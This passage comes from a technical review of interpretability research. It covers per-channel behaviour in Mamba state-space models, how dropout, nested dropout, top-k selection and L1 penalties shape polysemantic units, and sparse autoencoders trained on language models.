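This is the channel's filter K_c, which now depends on the text. If a channel has one state coordinate, a constant decay of 0.5, and B̄ and C equal to 1, its matrix for three tokens has rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.25, 0.5, 1). With a decay of 0.9, the last row would be (0.81, 0.9, 1).

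A small image model of this kind has 384 channels, while a comparable transformer has 3 attention heads per layer. But the channels' matrices are more alike than you might expect from these counts, because all the channels in a layer share the vectors that act as queries and keys, and differ only in their step sizes and decays.

Ali and colleagues averaged the matrices over all channels to make heat maps of which parts of an image influence a classifier's output. They compared these maps with hand-labelled outlines of the objects. Their best method for Mamba classified 74.7% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 79.3% for a similar method on a transformer. Averaging removes any differences between channels, so these results are not evidence about what a single channel means.

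Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) examined channels one at a time in *LongMamba*. In the middle layer of a 130-million-parameter Mamba, they found local channels, which drew only on nearby tokens, and global channels, which reached back over the full training length of 2,000 tokens. To improve performance on longer texts, their method makes the global channels skip tokens with a small step size, so that these tokens neither update nor decay the memory. It leaves the local channels unchanged.

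On a set of long-text tasks, this raised the average score of a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba from 8.4 to 17.3, while an earlier method that removed tokens from all channels reached 13.4. Ye and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from treating the two kinds of channel differently. This is plausible, but the two methods also choose tokens differently.

The line between local and global channels is not sharp. For this model, the best cutoff classed a channel as global if it kept more than 10⁻³⁰ of its initial state over 2,000 tokens. A channel at that cutoff has a half-life of about 20 tokens, assuming it decays at a steady rate. For a Mamba-2 model, the best cutoff was 0.05, which gives a half-life of about 460 tokens. So trained channels differ in how far back they reach, as in the two-channel example, but we can't infer which feature a channel carries from its reach.

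### Following names through the layers

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a task called indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone. The model should continue with "Lucas", and the 370-million-parameter Mamba does so about 96% of the time.

To find the layers responsible, they replaced a layer's input at one token with its input from a prompt that differed in one name. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. They then looked for small sets of layers that could solve the task when no other layers carried prompt-specific information between tokens. Layer 39 was in every set, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them, so layer 0 probably processes each token mostly on its own.

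The convolution in layer 39 moves each name one position forward. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the part of the convolution that reads the previous token, the model's answer changed at the position just after a name. This part has one weight for each of the 2,048 channels, and they replaced all the weights together, so the experiment doesn't show which channels perform this step.

They could also rewrite names directly. For each name and position, they averaged the vectors that entered layer 39's recurrence just after the name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time. The averages for the first three name positions were interchangeable with one another, but much less so with those for the two later positions, where a name appears for the second time. This is good evidence that the layer represents names as directions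 in its inner channels, but the experiment does not show whether a direction lies along one channel or spreads over all 2,048.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found the same one-position delay in a smaller Mamba on a different task. The task is to predict B when a text contains A followed by B and later A again. The convolution in layer 17 combines A and B at the token after B, and the recurrence stores the result there. Neither study could explain why the model waits for the next token.

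*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies a similar method to factual recall. Blocking the convolution and recurrence in early and middle layers at tokens outside the subject's name reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 50%. This too is evidence about layers and token positions.

### Contributions from each token

*LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) splits the output of a Mamba block into one vector for each earlier token. The SiLU before the recurrence prevents an exact split, because it does not preserve sums. If two tokens each contribute 1 to a channel after the convolution, SiLU(2) is 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso accept this error and apply SiLU to each contribution separately, which worked better than the other approximations they tried.

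They tested the method on small models trained to copy a string of 50 tokens, where the correct source of each output is known. For Mamba-2, their main version had an average precision of 0.86, compared with 0.49 for the hidden attention of Ali and colleagues. It also matched translated words to their source words more accurately.

The decomposition became exact in a Mamba-2 model that had its SiLU removed and was then trained further. This model scored 83.3 on a standard scale of translation quality, almost the same as the 83.6 scored by a model that kept the SiLU and had the same extra training. The model evidently does not depend much on this nonlinearity. Its channels would still be privileged without it, because the convolution and the gate single out the same axes.

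LaTIM combines all the channels into one number, so its scores describe tokens and layers rather than individual channels. The main version uses the length of each token's contribution to the residual stream. Rotating the stream does not change that length, so a contribution in one coordinate would get the same score as one of equal length spread across all of them.

### Sparse autoencoders on Mamba and Pythia

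Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of the 130-million-parameter Mamba and of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token.

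In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared the same Mamba with the smaller Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They measured the overlap between two features as the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is active. They counted a Mamba feature as aligned if its highest overlap with any Pythia feature was above 0.35, and 99.98% of the Mamba features met this threshold.

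This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The highest overlap for any feature was 0.41. If two features are equally common, that means each is active on 58% of the tokens where the other is. Features that are often active can also overlap by chance. Two unrelated features, each active on 55% of all tokens, would have an overlap of 0.38. Nagaraj and colleagues chose their cutoffs after seeing the data and did not compare their results with random pairs, which they acknowledge.

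They also describe a Mamba feature that responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capitals in foreign words. Its closest match in Pythia responds only to line breaks after a time in a table. They suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated features. But their Mamba autoencoder had 12,288 dictionary entries and their Pythia autoencoder had 32,768, and a smaller dictionary could also combine features that a larger one would separate.

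Both comparisons concern learned directions in the residual stream. Nagaraj and colleagues sometimes call these directions neurons, but each one is an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary, not a channel of the model.

### Channels against random directions

None of these studies tests whether single inner channels are easier to interpret than random directions in the same space, and no other published work seems to either. One could test this by rotating the channels after the SiLU and repeating the measurement, as Bau and colleagues did for image classifiers.

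Wang and colleagues came closest to examining the channels themselves. They correlated Pythia's MLP neurons with Mamba's channels after the SiLU and found almost no similarity. However, a channel can have a clear meaning without a counterpart in another model. Wang and colleagues also did not repeat the comparison with rotated channels.

Experiments that intervene on channels tend to choose them by memory length or variability. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) ranks channels by decay and switches off either the third of them with the longest memory or the third with the shortest. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) amplify parts of layer 20 that vary strongly across inputs in a 130-million-parameter Mamba. They call these parts subspaces, but there are 768 of them, matching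 the width of the residual stream, so each is apparently a single coordinate.

As a control, Mohan and colleagues also amplified random subspaces. On a test of following instructions, the model's accuracy was 72.5% with their chosen subspaces amplified and 67.0% with random ones amplified. It was also 72.5% with no amplification, so in this comparison amplifying the chosen subspaces didn't improve accuracy, while amplifying random ones lowered it. They had chosen 668 of the 768 subspaces, which is not a small group of special coordinates, and the control used other subspaces of the same kind instead of random directions.

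De Varda and colleagues included three Mamba models in their comparison with random rotations, but they used the models' hidden vectors rather than the expanded channels inside a block. The convolution, SiLU and gate act on those expanded channels, which gives a stronger reason to expect alignment there.

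## Dropout, redundancy and reliance on single units

Gates, convolutions and activation functions act on single coordinates every time a network runs, but dropout usually does so only during training. Dropout is a common way to prevent overfitting. It sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero, so the network can't depend on any one of them being present. In the simplest networks, this spreads features over several units rather than making each unit more meaningful by itself.

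### A random mask on every coordinate

At each training step, dropout independently keeps each hidden coordinate with probability θ and otherwise sets it to zero. It divides the coordinates it keeps by θ so that each coordinate's average value stays the same. A dropout rate of 20% means θ = 0.8.

A mask that sets the second coordinate to zero does not commute with a 45-degree rotation. Without the division by θ, masking the vector (3, 1) and then rotating it gives (2.12, 2.12), while rotating it and then masking it gives (1.41, 0).

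Because the masks are random, we should also check that the rotation changes the set of possible results and not just their order. The four possible masks turn (3, 1) into (3, 1), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If we rotate the vector by 45°, apply each mask and rotate back, we get (3, 1), (1, −1), (2, 2) and (0, 0). The rotated network therefore trains with different noise.

Reordering the coordinates only swaps equally likely dropout masks, and rescaling a coordinate commutes with every mask. During training, dropout therefore leaves the same symmetry as a gate whose entries vary independently. After training, no masks are applied, so dropout can affect the coordinates only through the learned weights.

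### The penalty that the masks add

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, worked out this effect for a network with one linear hidden layer of r units. Unit i computes hᵢ = vᵢ · x from the input and adds hᵢuᵢ to the output, where vᵢ holds its incoming weights and uᵢ its outgoing weights. With dropout, the output is

ŷ = (b₁/θ)h₁u₁ + … + (bᵣ/θ)hᵣuᵣ,

where each bᵢ is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise.

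The expected squared error of a random output is the squared error of its average plus its variance. Here the average is the output without dropout, because bᵢ/θ averages 1. The variance of bᵢ/θ is θ(1 − θ)/θ² = (1 − θ)/θ, which we can call λ. The masks are independent, so the variances of the r terms add up to

λ(h₁²‖u₁‖² + … + hᵣ²‖uᵣ‖²).

If the input coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, hᵢ² averages ‖vᵢ‖². Training with dropout therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus the penalty

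λ(‖u₁‖²‖v₁‖² + … + ‖uᵣ‖²‖vᵣ‖²).

A dropout rate of 20% gives λ = 0.25, and a rate of 50% gives λ = 1.

An L2 penalty on a linear autoencoder fixes the scale of each hidden coordinate, but rotating the hidden coordinates leaves the penalty unchanged. Dropout induces a penalty that usually changes under rotation but doesn't fix the scale, since doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights has no effect on the penalty.

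### Equal norms

The effect of a rotation is easiest to see with tied weights, where each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are the same vector uᵢ. The penalty is then λ times the sum of ‖uᵢ‖⁴. Suppose there are two units, with u₁ = (2, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1). The network computes (4x₁, x₂), and each unit responds to one input feature. The squared lengths of the vectors are 4 and 1, so the penalty is λ(16 + 1) = 17λ.

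Rotating the hidden coordinates by 45 degrees changes the weights to (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). The network still computes (4x₁, x₂), but both weight vectors now have squared length 2.5, so the penalty is λ(6.25 + 6.25) = 12.5λ. Rotating by an angle φ gives a penalty of λ(12.5 + 4.5 cos² 2φ), which is highest when the features lie on the axes and lowest when they lie halfway between them.

Dropout thus favours two polysemantic units here, even though there is no superposition and two dimensions are enough to give each feature its own unit. The penalty depends on the axes, so they are privileged, but it pushes the features away from them.

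The same argument works for any number of units. A rotation preserves the sum of the squared lengths, and for a fixed sum, the sum of the fourth powers of the lengths is smallest when the lengths are all equal. Mianjy and colleagues prove that some rotation always makes them equal, so every optimal network with tied weights has hidden units of equal norm. Every local minimum also has this property, however low the dropout rate.

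Without tied weights, the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ must be the same for every unit. Rotating a given network may not make these products equal, but some other choice of weights always computes the same function with equal products. Mianjy and colleagues checked the result by training linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units. The variance of the products fell to zero during training, and fell faster with more dropout.

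Dropout also changes which function the network learns. Suppose the target is again (4x₁, x₂), whose features have strengths 4 and 1. Mianjy and colleagues' formula for the optimal network subtracts the same amount from every strength and removes any feature whose strength would become negative.

| Dropout rate | Strength of feature 1 | Strength of feature 2 | What the two units respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
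| 20% | 3.5 | 0.5 | Both features |
| 50% | 2.67 | 0 | Feature 1 only |

At 20% dropout, both units are polysemantic. At 50%, the weaker feature disappears and the two units become copies of each other, up to sign, so both are monosemantic. Even in this small example, more dropout does not always produce more polysemantic units.

### Bases that dropout cannot tell apart

With two units and features of unequal strength, the 45-degree rotation is the only solution, apart from the order and signs of the units. Larger networks have many solutions. A rotation of r coordinates has r(r − 1)/2 angles, and making the r norms equal imposes r − 1 conditions. This typically leaves (r − 1)(r − 2)/2 angles free, which is 1 for 3 units, 36 for 10 units and 130,305 for 512 units.

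Some of these solutions are easier to interpret than others. Suppose four features have squared lengths 4, 3, 2 and 1. If we mix the first with the fourth and the second with the third, each pair at 45 degrees, every unit has a squared length of 2.5 and responds to two features. If we instead mix all four in equal proportions, every unit has the same squared length as before but responds to all four features. Both solutions have the same dropout penalty. Mianjy and colleagues give a rotation that mixes all the features equally for any number of units that is a power of 2.

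If all the features are equally strong, every rotation is optimal. With two features of squared length 2.5, the penalty is 12.5λ at every angle, including the one that puts each feature on its own axis. Dropout in a linear network therefore favours units of equal strength, not polysemantic units as such. Mixing strong features with weak ones is one way to make the units equal.

All this assumes that the hidden layer is linear. ReLU also restricts which rotations are possible and may encourage features to align with the axes, while dropout discourages this. The theorem doesn't show which effect is stronger.

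### Dropping units in a fixed order

Standard dropout evens out the units because it treats them all alike. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) changed this in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* by dropping units in a fixed order. At each step, nested dropout picks a random cutoff b, keeps units 1 to b and drops the rest, so the first unit is always present.

Suppose the data have variance 4 along one direction and 1 along another, and an autoencoder with two hidden coordinates represents them using perpendicular decoder directions of length 1. The cutoff, which is the number of coordinates kept, is 1 or 2 with equal probability. When the autoencoder keeps both coordinates, it can reconstruct the data perfectly in any rotated basis. When it keeps only the first, the error is the variance that the first decoder direction doesn't capture.

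| What the first coordinate holds | Error with one coordinate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger direction | 1 | 0.5 |
| An equal mixture | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| The weaker direction | 4 | 2 |

The best solution puts the stronger direction on the first coordinate and the weaker one on the second. Rippel and colleagues prove this more generally for linear autoencoders whose decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If the variances all differ, the optimal hidden coordinates are the principal directions in order of decreasing variance, though their signs remain arbitrary. The ordering doesn't worsen the reconstruction, because every optimal solution under nested dropout is also optimal for an ordinary autoencoder that keeps all its coordinates.

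Nested dropout therefore breaks the rotational symmetry much as giving each coordinate its own L2 penalty does. It can also be slow to align the coordinates, as Bao and colleagues found, partly because later units are present so rarely that they receive little training. In an autoencoder with 100 units, Rippel and colleagues chose cutoffs such that the last unit was present in only about 0.003% of samples. To deal with this, they froze each early unit once it had converged and kept training the rest.

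### Ordered sparse autoencoders

More recent work uses nested dropout to make sparse autoencoders more consistent. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights often learn different features, and even the features they share appear in a different order. An earlier design, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, trains a few nested groups of entries to reconstruct the activations, which orders the groups but not the entries within each group. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, apply nested dropout to every entry instead.

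One theorem about ordered autoencoders applies to data built from a dictionary of true features, with at most m features present at a time. According to the theorem, if any 2m of the features are linearly independent and their strengths are never negative, the best ordered autoencoder recovers exactly these features, from the most common to the rarest.

The claim about order needs a further assumption, because nested dropout minimises squared error, which depends on how strong a feature is as well as how common it is. Suppose two perpendicular features never occur together. One is present in half the inputs at strength 1, and the other in a quarter of them at strength 3. Leaving out the first adds 0.5 to the average squared error, while leaving out the second adds 2.25, so the rarer feature should come first.

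This problem did not arise in the synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, because all features had the same distribution of strengths. The data contained 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five present at a time. The average cosine similarity between paired learned and true features was 0.81 for the ordered autoencoder and 0.50 for the best alternative. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.73 for the ordered autoencoder and 0.12 for the best alternative.

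The results on language models were more mixed. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2 2B, the order of features agreed well between training runs, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. The early features also matched more closely than those of Matryoshka autoencoders, but the later ones matched less closely, which lowered the average over all 4,096 features.

Agreement in the later entries can also be misleading. On a smaller model, Pythia-70M, two ordered autoencoders that started from the same weights but trained on different text put their features in almost the same order. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later entries had barely changed from their starting weights. A feature that reappears in every run can still be hard to interpret.

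### Copies and the limits of robustness

Early experiments on ordinary dropout tested whether it made networks less reliant on a few units. A network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several units. If the dropout rate is 30%, all three copies of a piece of information stored in three units disappear only 2.7% of the time. But if a researcher removes 80% of the units at random after training, all three disappear 51% of the time.

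Morcos and colleagues therefore predicted in 2018 that dropout would protect networks only up to about the rate used in training, because making more copies than that rate requires would not improve performance during training. They trained small networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, using correct labels for some networks and random labels, which had to be memorised, for others.

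All the networks lost little training accuracy while the share of removed units was below the training dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks that had memorised random labels. The networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates. So even with dropout, a network's reliance on a few units depended heavily on whether it had learned a pattern or memorised its answers.

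This experiment shows how widely a network spreads its information, but not whether its units are polysemantic. For example, a network with three identical units that detect only French is robust to losing one, even though all three are monosemantic.

### Redundancy as a cause of polysemantic neurons

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argued that redundancy can make neurons polysemantic. They treated each layer as a noisy channel in which dropout erases a fraction D of the neurons. Without redundancy, each layer loses a fraction D of the information that reaches it, so only (1 − D)ᴺ remains after N layers. If each layer can correct the errors from the one before, the network can pass on about 1 − D of the information however deep it is. With a dropout rate of 20% and ten layers, about 80% of the information remains with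 error correction, compared with 11% without redundancy.

Copying each neuron is a simple way to correct errors, but it uses more neurons than necessary. To protect features a and b against the loss of any one neuron, a network could use four neurons that store a, a, b and b. But three neurons that store a, b and a + b are enough, because any two of them determine the third. The neuron that stores a + b is polysemantic. For ten features, copying needs 20 neurons, while adding one neuron for the sum of all ten needs only 11 in total.

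Redundancy makes neurons polysemantic only when the layer is too narrow to hold separate copies of each feature, or when training happens to find a code that uses fewer neurons. Marshall and Kirchner define a monosemantic code as one that matches features to neurons one to one. This definition rules out copies, so it makes the link between redundancy and polysemantic neurons look stronger than it is.

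Their experiments support the claim about redundancy. They trained image autoencoders on CIFAR-10 with different dropout rates and measured how the variance of the hidden activations was spread across its principal directions. With more dropout, fewer directions held most of the variance, as expected from a redundant code. But rotating the activations does not change these variances, so this measurement cannot show whether individual neurons are polysemantic.

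Marshall and Kirchner also found that random projections of the activations explained more of the variation in the input when the dropout rate was higher. They leave open whether redundancy makes a whole layer easier to interpret even as it makes single neurons harder to interpret. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, applies their explanation to large language models, although Marshall and Kirchner did not use such models in their dropout experiments.

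### Fewer interpretable channels

In 2018, Zhou and colleagues provided more direct evidence about single units by comparing two versions of AlexNet trained to recognise places. Both used dropout in their fully connected layers, but one also dropped half the channels of the last convolutional layer at each training step.

Network Dissection, which compares a unit's activity with labelled regions of images, found far fewer interpretable channels in that layer when it had dropout. Removing a single channel also did much less damage to the class it affected most. Single channels in the layer before, which had no dropout, became more important for particular classes, so some of the specialised processing may have moved there, where the masks did not disrupt it. Overall accuracy was 2% lower with the extra dropout.

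Copying could explain why removing one channel did less damage, but not why fewer channels were interpretable, since a copy of an interpretable channel would also be interpretable. Either the features had spread across channels, as in the linear example, or the layer represented fewer recognisable concepts in any direction. Searching over rotated bases could help distinguish these explanations, because concepts that had only moved off the axes should reappear in some other basis.

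### More features per unit, fewer features overall

If dropout makes a network spread each feature over more units, it may have room for fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this by training a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations and estimating its effective number of features. They first calculate each entry's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number is

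F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …).

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F falls to about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition, which is above 1 when the network represents more effective features than it has neurons.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, each of which asks whether four bits contain an odd number of ones. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 90%, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to half. The narrowest networks lost the most. This fits the explanation that redundancy uses up capacity, since wider networks have more neurons to spare.

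The result is compatible with the claim that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the two concern different quantities. Suppose eight neurons represent eight features, one each. With dropout, the network might keep only four features and spread each over four neurons. That gives 16 connections between features and neurons, so each neuron now responds to two features instead of one. Superposition, as Bereska and colleagues measure it, has fallen from 1 to 0.5 because the number of features has halved, even though every neuron has become polysemantic.

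The experiment did not measure how many features each neuron responded to, so it is unknown whether this happened in their networks. The linear example with 50% dropout shows another possibility, in which the number of features falls and every unit becomes monosemantic.

Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some features may be missing because the networks no longer solved the corresponding tasks. With 16 neurons and 90% dropout, only 1.6 neurons on average remain active during a training step. F can also fall without any feature disappearing, if the activation becomes less evenly distributed. Bereska and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and it comes from small networks on one kind of task.

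### Whether independent noise favours independent units

The original motivation for dropout, however, was to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only together with particular other units. Since dropout removes units independently, a unit that is useful without the others should have an advantage, which might seem to favour a separate meaning for each unit.

We can use the penalty of Mianjy and colleagues to see how far this argument holds. Suppose a linear network has to output the feature b, where a and b are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. It could store 10a + b in one unit and 10a in another, and subtract the second from the first. If dropout removes either unit, the large 10a terms no longer cancel.

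| How the network stores b | Dropout penalty |
|---|---|
| As the difference between 10a + b and 10a | 201λ |
| In one unit | 1λ |
| In two units, each contributing half | 0.5λ |

Dropout strongly discourages the fragile combination, as its inventors intended. But it also favours representing a feature with two units rather than one, because losing one of two equal contributions does less damage than losing the only one. Dropout can therefore discourage units from depending on each other without giving each unit its own feature.

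Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, examined this distinction in networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. They trained a "student" network to imitate a fixed "teacher" network of the same kind, using random inputs and a new example at each step. When the number of inputs is very large, exact equations describe the whole course of training.

In one case, the student network had two hidden units and the teacher had one. With or without dropout, each student unit learned the teacher's weights plus some random error, so both units represented the same feature. Without dropout, the units trained on the same examples and picked up similar errors. With dropout, they trained together only part of the time, so their errors were less correlated and partly cancelled when the network added their outputs. This improved performance even though each unit matched the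 teacher less closely.

Mori and Mignacco then gave the student and the teacher equal numbers of hidden units and analysed training with a small learning rate. Early in training, every student unit resembles all the teacher units equally. Without dropout, this state is unstable, and each student unit eventually specialises, coming to resemble mainly one teacher unit. With dropout, the student units still specialise, though imperfectly, until the dropout rate exceeds a critical value, above which the early state is stable and they never specialise.

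So in a nonlinear network, mild dropout doesn't always prevent units from taking on separate features. The linear theorem doesn't capture this because a linear network can rotate its hidden units without changing its function, whereas a nonlinear student can usually reproduce the teacher's function only by matching the teacher's units individually.

Specialised units did not always give the best performance either. With two student units and one teacher unit, specialisation means that one student unit learns the teacher's weights and the other becomes inactive. When the training labels were very noisy, a student specialised in this way if it kept each unit 96% of the time, but one that kept each unit only 70% of the time made smaller errors without specialising.

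## Top-k selection, winner-take-all and L1 activation penalties

Dropout removes coordinates at random, so a network can protect a feature by spreading it over several units. Top-k selection removes the smallest coordinates, and an L1 activation penalty penalizes each nonzero coordinate in proportion to its magnitude. Both discourage spreading, so one might expect the network to give each feature its own unit.

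### Sparse activations and their symmetries

Top-k selection keeps the k largest entries of a vector and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, it turns (5, 1, 3, 2) into (5, 0, 3, 0). Some versions compare absolute values, so large negative entries are kept too. With k = 1, only the largest entry remains, which is the simplest kind of winner-take-all competition. Researchers also use "winner-take-all" for a training process in which one unit gradually takes over a feature from all the others.

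The L1 activation penalty adds λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …) to the training loss instead of changing the vector directly. Training therefore favors a larger activation only if it reduces the rest of the loss by more than it increases the penalty.

Top-k selection has fewer symmetries than ReLU or a gate, which both allow a separate positive scale for each coordinate. Top-1 selection turns (3, 2) into (3, 0). If we double the second coordinate first, it turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), and the next layer can't recover the 3. The remaining symmetries are therefore permutations and one positive scale for the whole vector. Only permutations and sign flips preserve the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) of every vector.

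### Which basis costs least

The vector (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), whose L1 norm is 1.41. Top-1 selection on the rotated vector keeps a single 0.71, which accounts for only half of the squared length. An L2 penalty is the same for both vectors because their squared entries add up to 1.

One can rotate any single vector onto an axis, but a network needs one basis for all its inputs. Whether some basis gives a lower average L1 penalty depends on the data. The table gives the average L1 norm for two independent features, stored either on the two axes or rotated by 45 degrees.

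| How each feature varies | On the axes | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with variance 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Present 10% of the time, at strength 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Present 80% of the time, at strength 1 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Two Gaussian features with equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. The average L1 penalty is therefore the same in every basis, and top-1 selection by absolute value keeps about 82% of the squared length in all of them. Both operations treat the axes differently from other directions, but with data like these, neither favors one rotation over another during training.

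Rare features have the lowest L1 penalty when each lies on its own axis, because usually at most one is present. Mixing gives a lower penalty when features are common. If both are present, the vector (1, 1) has an L1 norm of 2, but the rotation puts it on a single axis with a norm of 1.41. In this example, mixing lowers the average penalty once each feature is present more than 59% of the time. The features are independent, so the effect comes from how often they occur together, not from correlation. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for sparse autoencoders in general.

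Independent component analysis, an older method for a similar problem, looks for directions that separate mixtures of independent sources. As Kanavati and colleagues explain, it can recover the sources up to order, sign and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. An L1 penalty can find the features only if they are also sparse. Uniform features are not Gaussian, so independent component analysis can find them, but the last row of the table shows that the L1 penalty is lower along the diagonals between them.

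### More directions than dimensions

A rotation provides at most one axis per dimension. Sparse coding allows more features than dimensions by describing each data vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary.

Suppose three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, with A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The vector (0.5, 0.87) equals both A + B and −C. If feature strengths can be negative, the sparsest description is −C, even if A and B were the features present. Requiring nonnegative strengths makes A + B the only description with at most two features.

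A sparse description of a vector, using at most m directions, is unique if every set of 2m directions is linearly independent. If there were two different descriptions, subtracting one from the other would give a nontrivial combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. Wang and colleagues build their theorem about ordered autoencoders on this condition.

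A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such a dictionary. Top-k or an L1 penalty makes the encoder's output, called the code, sparse, and the decoder adds up one direction for each active entry. The sparsity singles out the axes of the code but not those of the model, because if we rotated the model's activations, we could rotate the encoder and decoder to match and the code would not change. The autoencoder can therefore find features in any direction, so an interpretable dictionary entry is not evidence that the model's coordinates are interpretable.

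### Shrinkage, competition and dead units

An L1 penalty shrinks the activations it keeps. Suppose an autoencoder should store the value 1 in an entry z, and the penalty's weight λ is 0.2. Minimising (1 − z)² + 0.2z gives z = 0.9. With the same penalty, an entry that should store 0.1 or less becomes zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested for this shrinkage by fixing each autoencoder's decoder and its choice of active entries, then finding the values of those entries that best reconstructed the input. The values tended to rise in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, but not in those trained with top-k.

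A network can also reduce its L1 penalty without changing its output, by halving a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weights. This halves the neuron's penalty and can be repeated indefinitely. People who train sparse autoencoders therefore usually fix the length of each decoder direction at 1 or use the same weights for encoding and decoding. Top-k doesn't need either constraint, because shrinking all the activations together doesn't change which are largest.

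Top-k also makes units compete. With k = 2, an activation of 3 is kept alongside 1 and 2 but set to zero alongside 4 and 5, so a unit's activity depends on the other units as well as on its own input. Top-k keeps the same number of entries active for every token, however much there is to represent. Gao and colleagues think this is probably not optimal.

A unit that top-k never selects receives no gradient, so it may never learn. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the units in the autoencoders of Gao and colleagues were dead in this way. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million units, by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead units to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Training with an L1 penalty can also leave units dead. In an earlier autoencoder trained this way, only 12 million of the 34 million units were alive.

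### Sparse autoencoders for images

In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained autoencoders on handwritten digits with top-k as the only nonlinearity. They started with a large k and lowered it during training, so that fewer units died early. A classifier trained on the resulting features misclassified 1.35% of digits with k = 25 and 2.10% with k = 10.

In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2015), the same two researchers selected the largest activations across examples instead of across units. Each unit keeps only its largest activations over a batch of images, for example the top 5%. No unit can die, because each one learns from some images in every batch. With 2,000 units, the classifier's error fell to 1.20%.

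The features depended on the degree of sparsity. When each unit kept 10% of its activations, the units learned tiny local patterns. At 5% they learned longer pen strokes, and at 2% they learned shapes too large to serve as parts of a digit. So sparsity does not simply reveal a fixed set of features already in the data. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible vector its own dictionary entry, but the dictionary would then have no structure.

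Makhzani and Frey also show how dropout differs from competition. They trained a convolutional autoencoder with 16 feature maps on photographs of house numbers, dropping half the hidden units at each step. All 16 filters learned to copy the input, so the network could use whichever copies survived. A rule that keeps only the largest activation in each feature map makes copying useless, since one pixel can't reconstruct an image. When they trained on ImageNet photographs with this rule and competition between images, the filters learned to detect corners, circles and blobs.

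### A dictionary for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-entry autoencoder, a dictionary separate from the model, on GPT-4's residual stream. It missed some of the information GPT-4 uses. When they replaced the stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% as much compute. The autoencoder also recovers 98.2% of the loss that deleting the activations would cause, but this more common measure is less informative, because deleting them is so harmful that even poor reconstructions score well.

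They also compared dictionary entries with the residual stream's own coordinates in GPT-2 small. Removing one dictionary entry had an effect concentrated on the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the possible output tokens. Removing one coordinate spread the effect over the equivalent of 60%, close to the 64% expected from a completely random effect. Single entries also predicted 61 properties of text, such as its language or sentiment, much better than single coordinates did. We would expect this if the stream contains meaningful directions that mostly don't lie along its axes.

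Even so, when Gao and colleagues looked at random activations instead of only the strongest, they found that many of the dictionary's entries were not monosemantic, especially for GPT-4.

### Polysemantic neurons that lie on the axes

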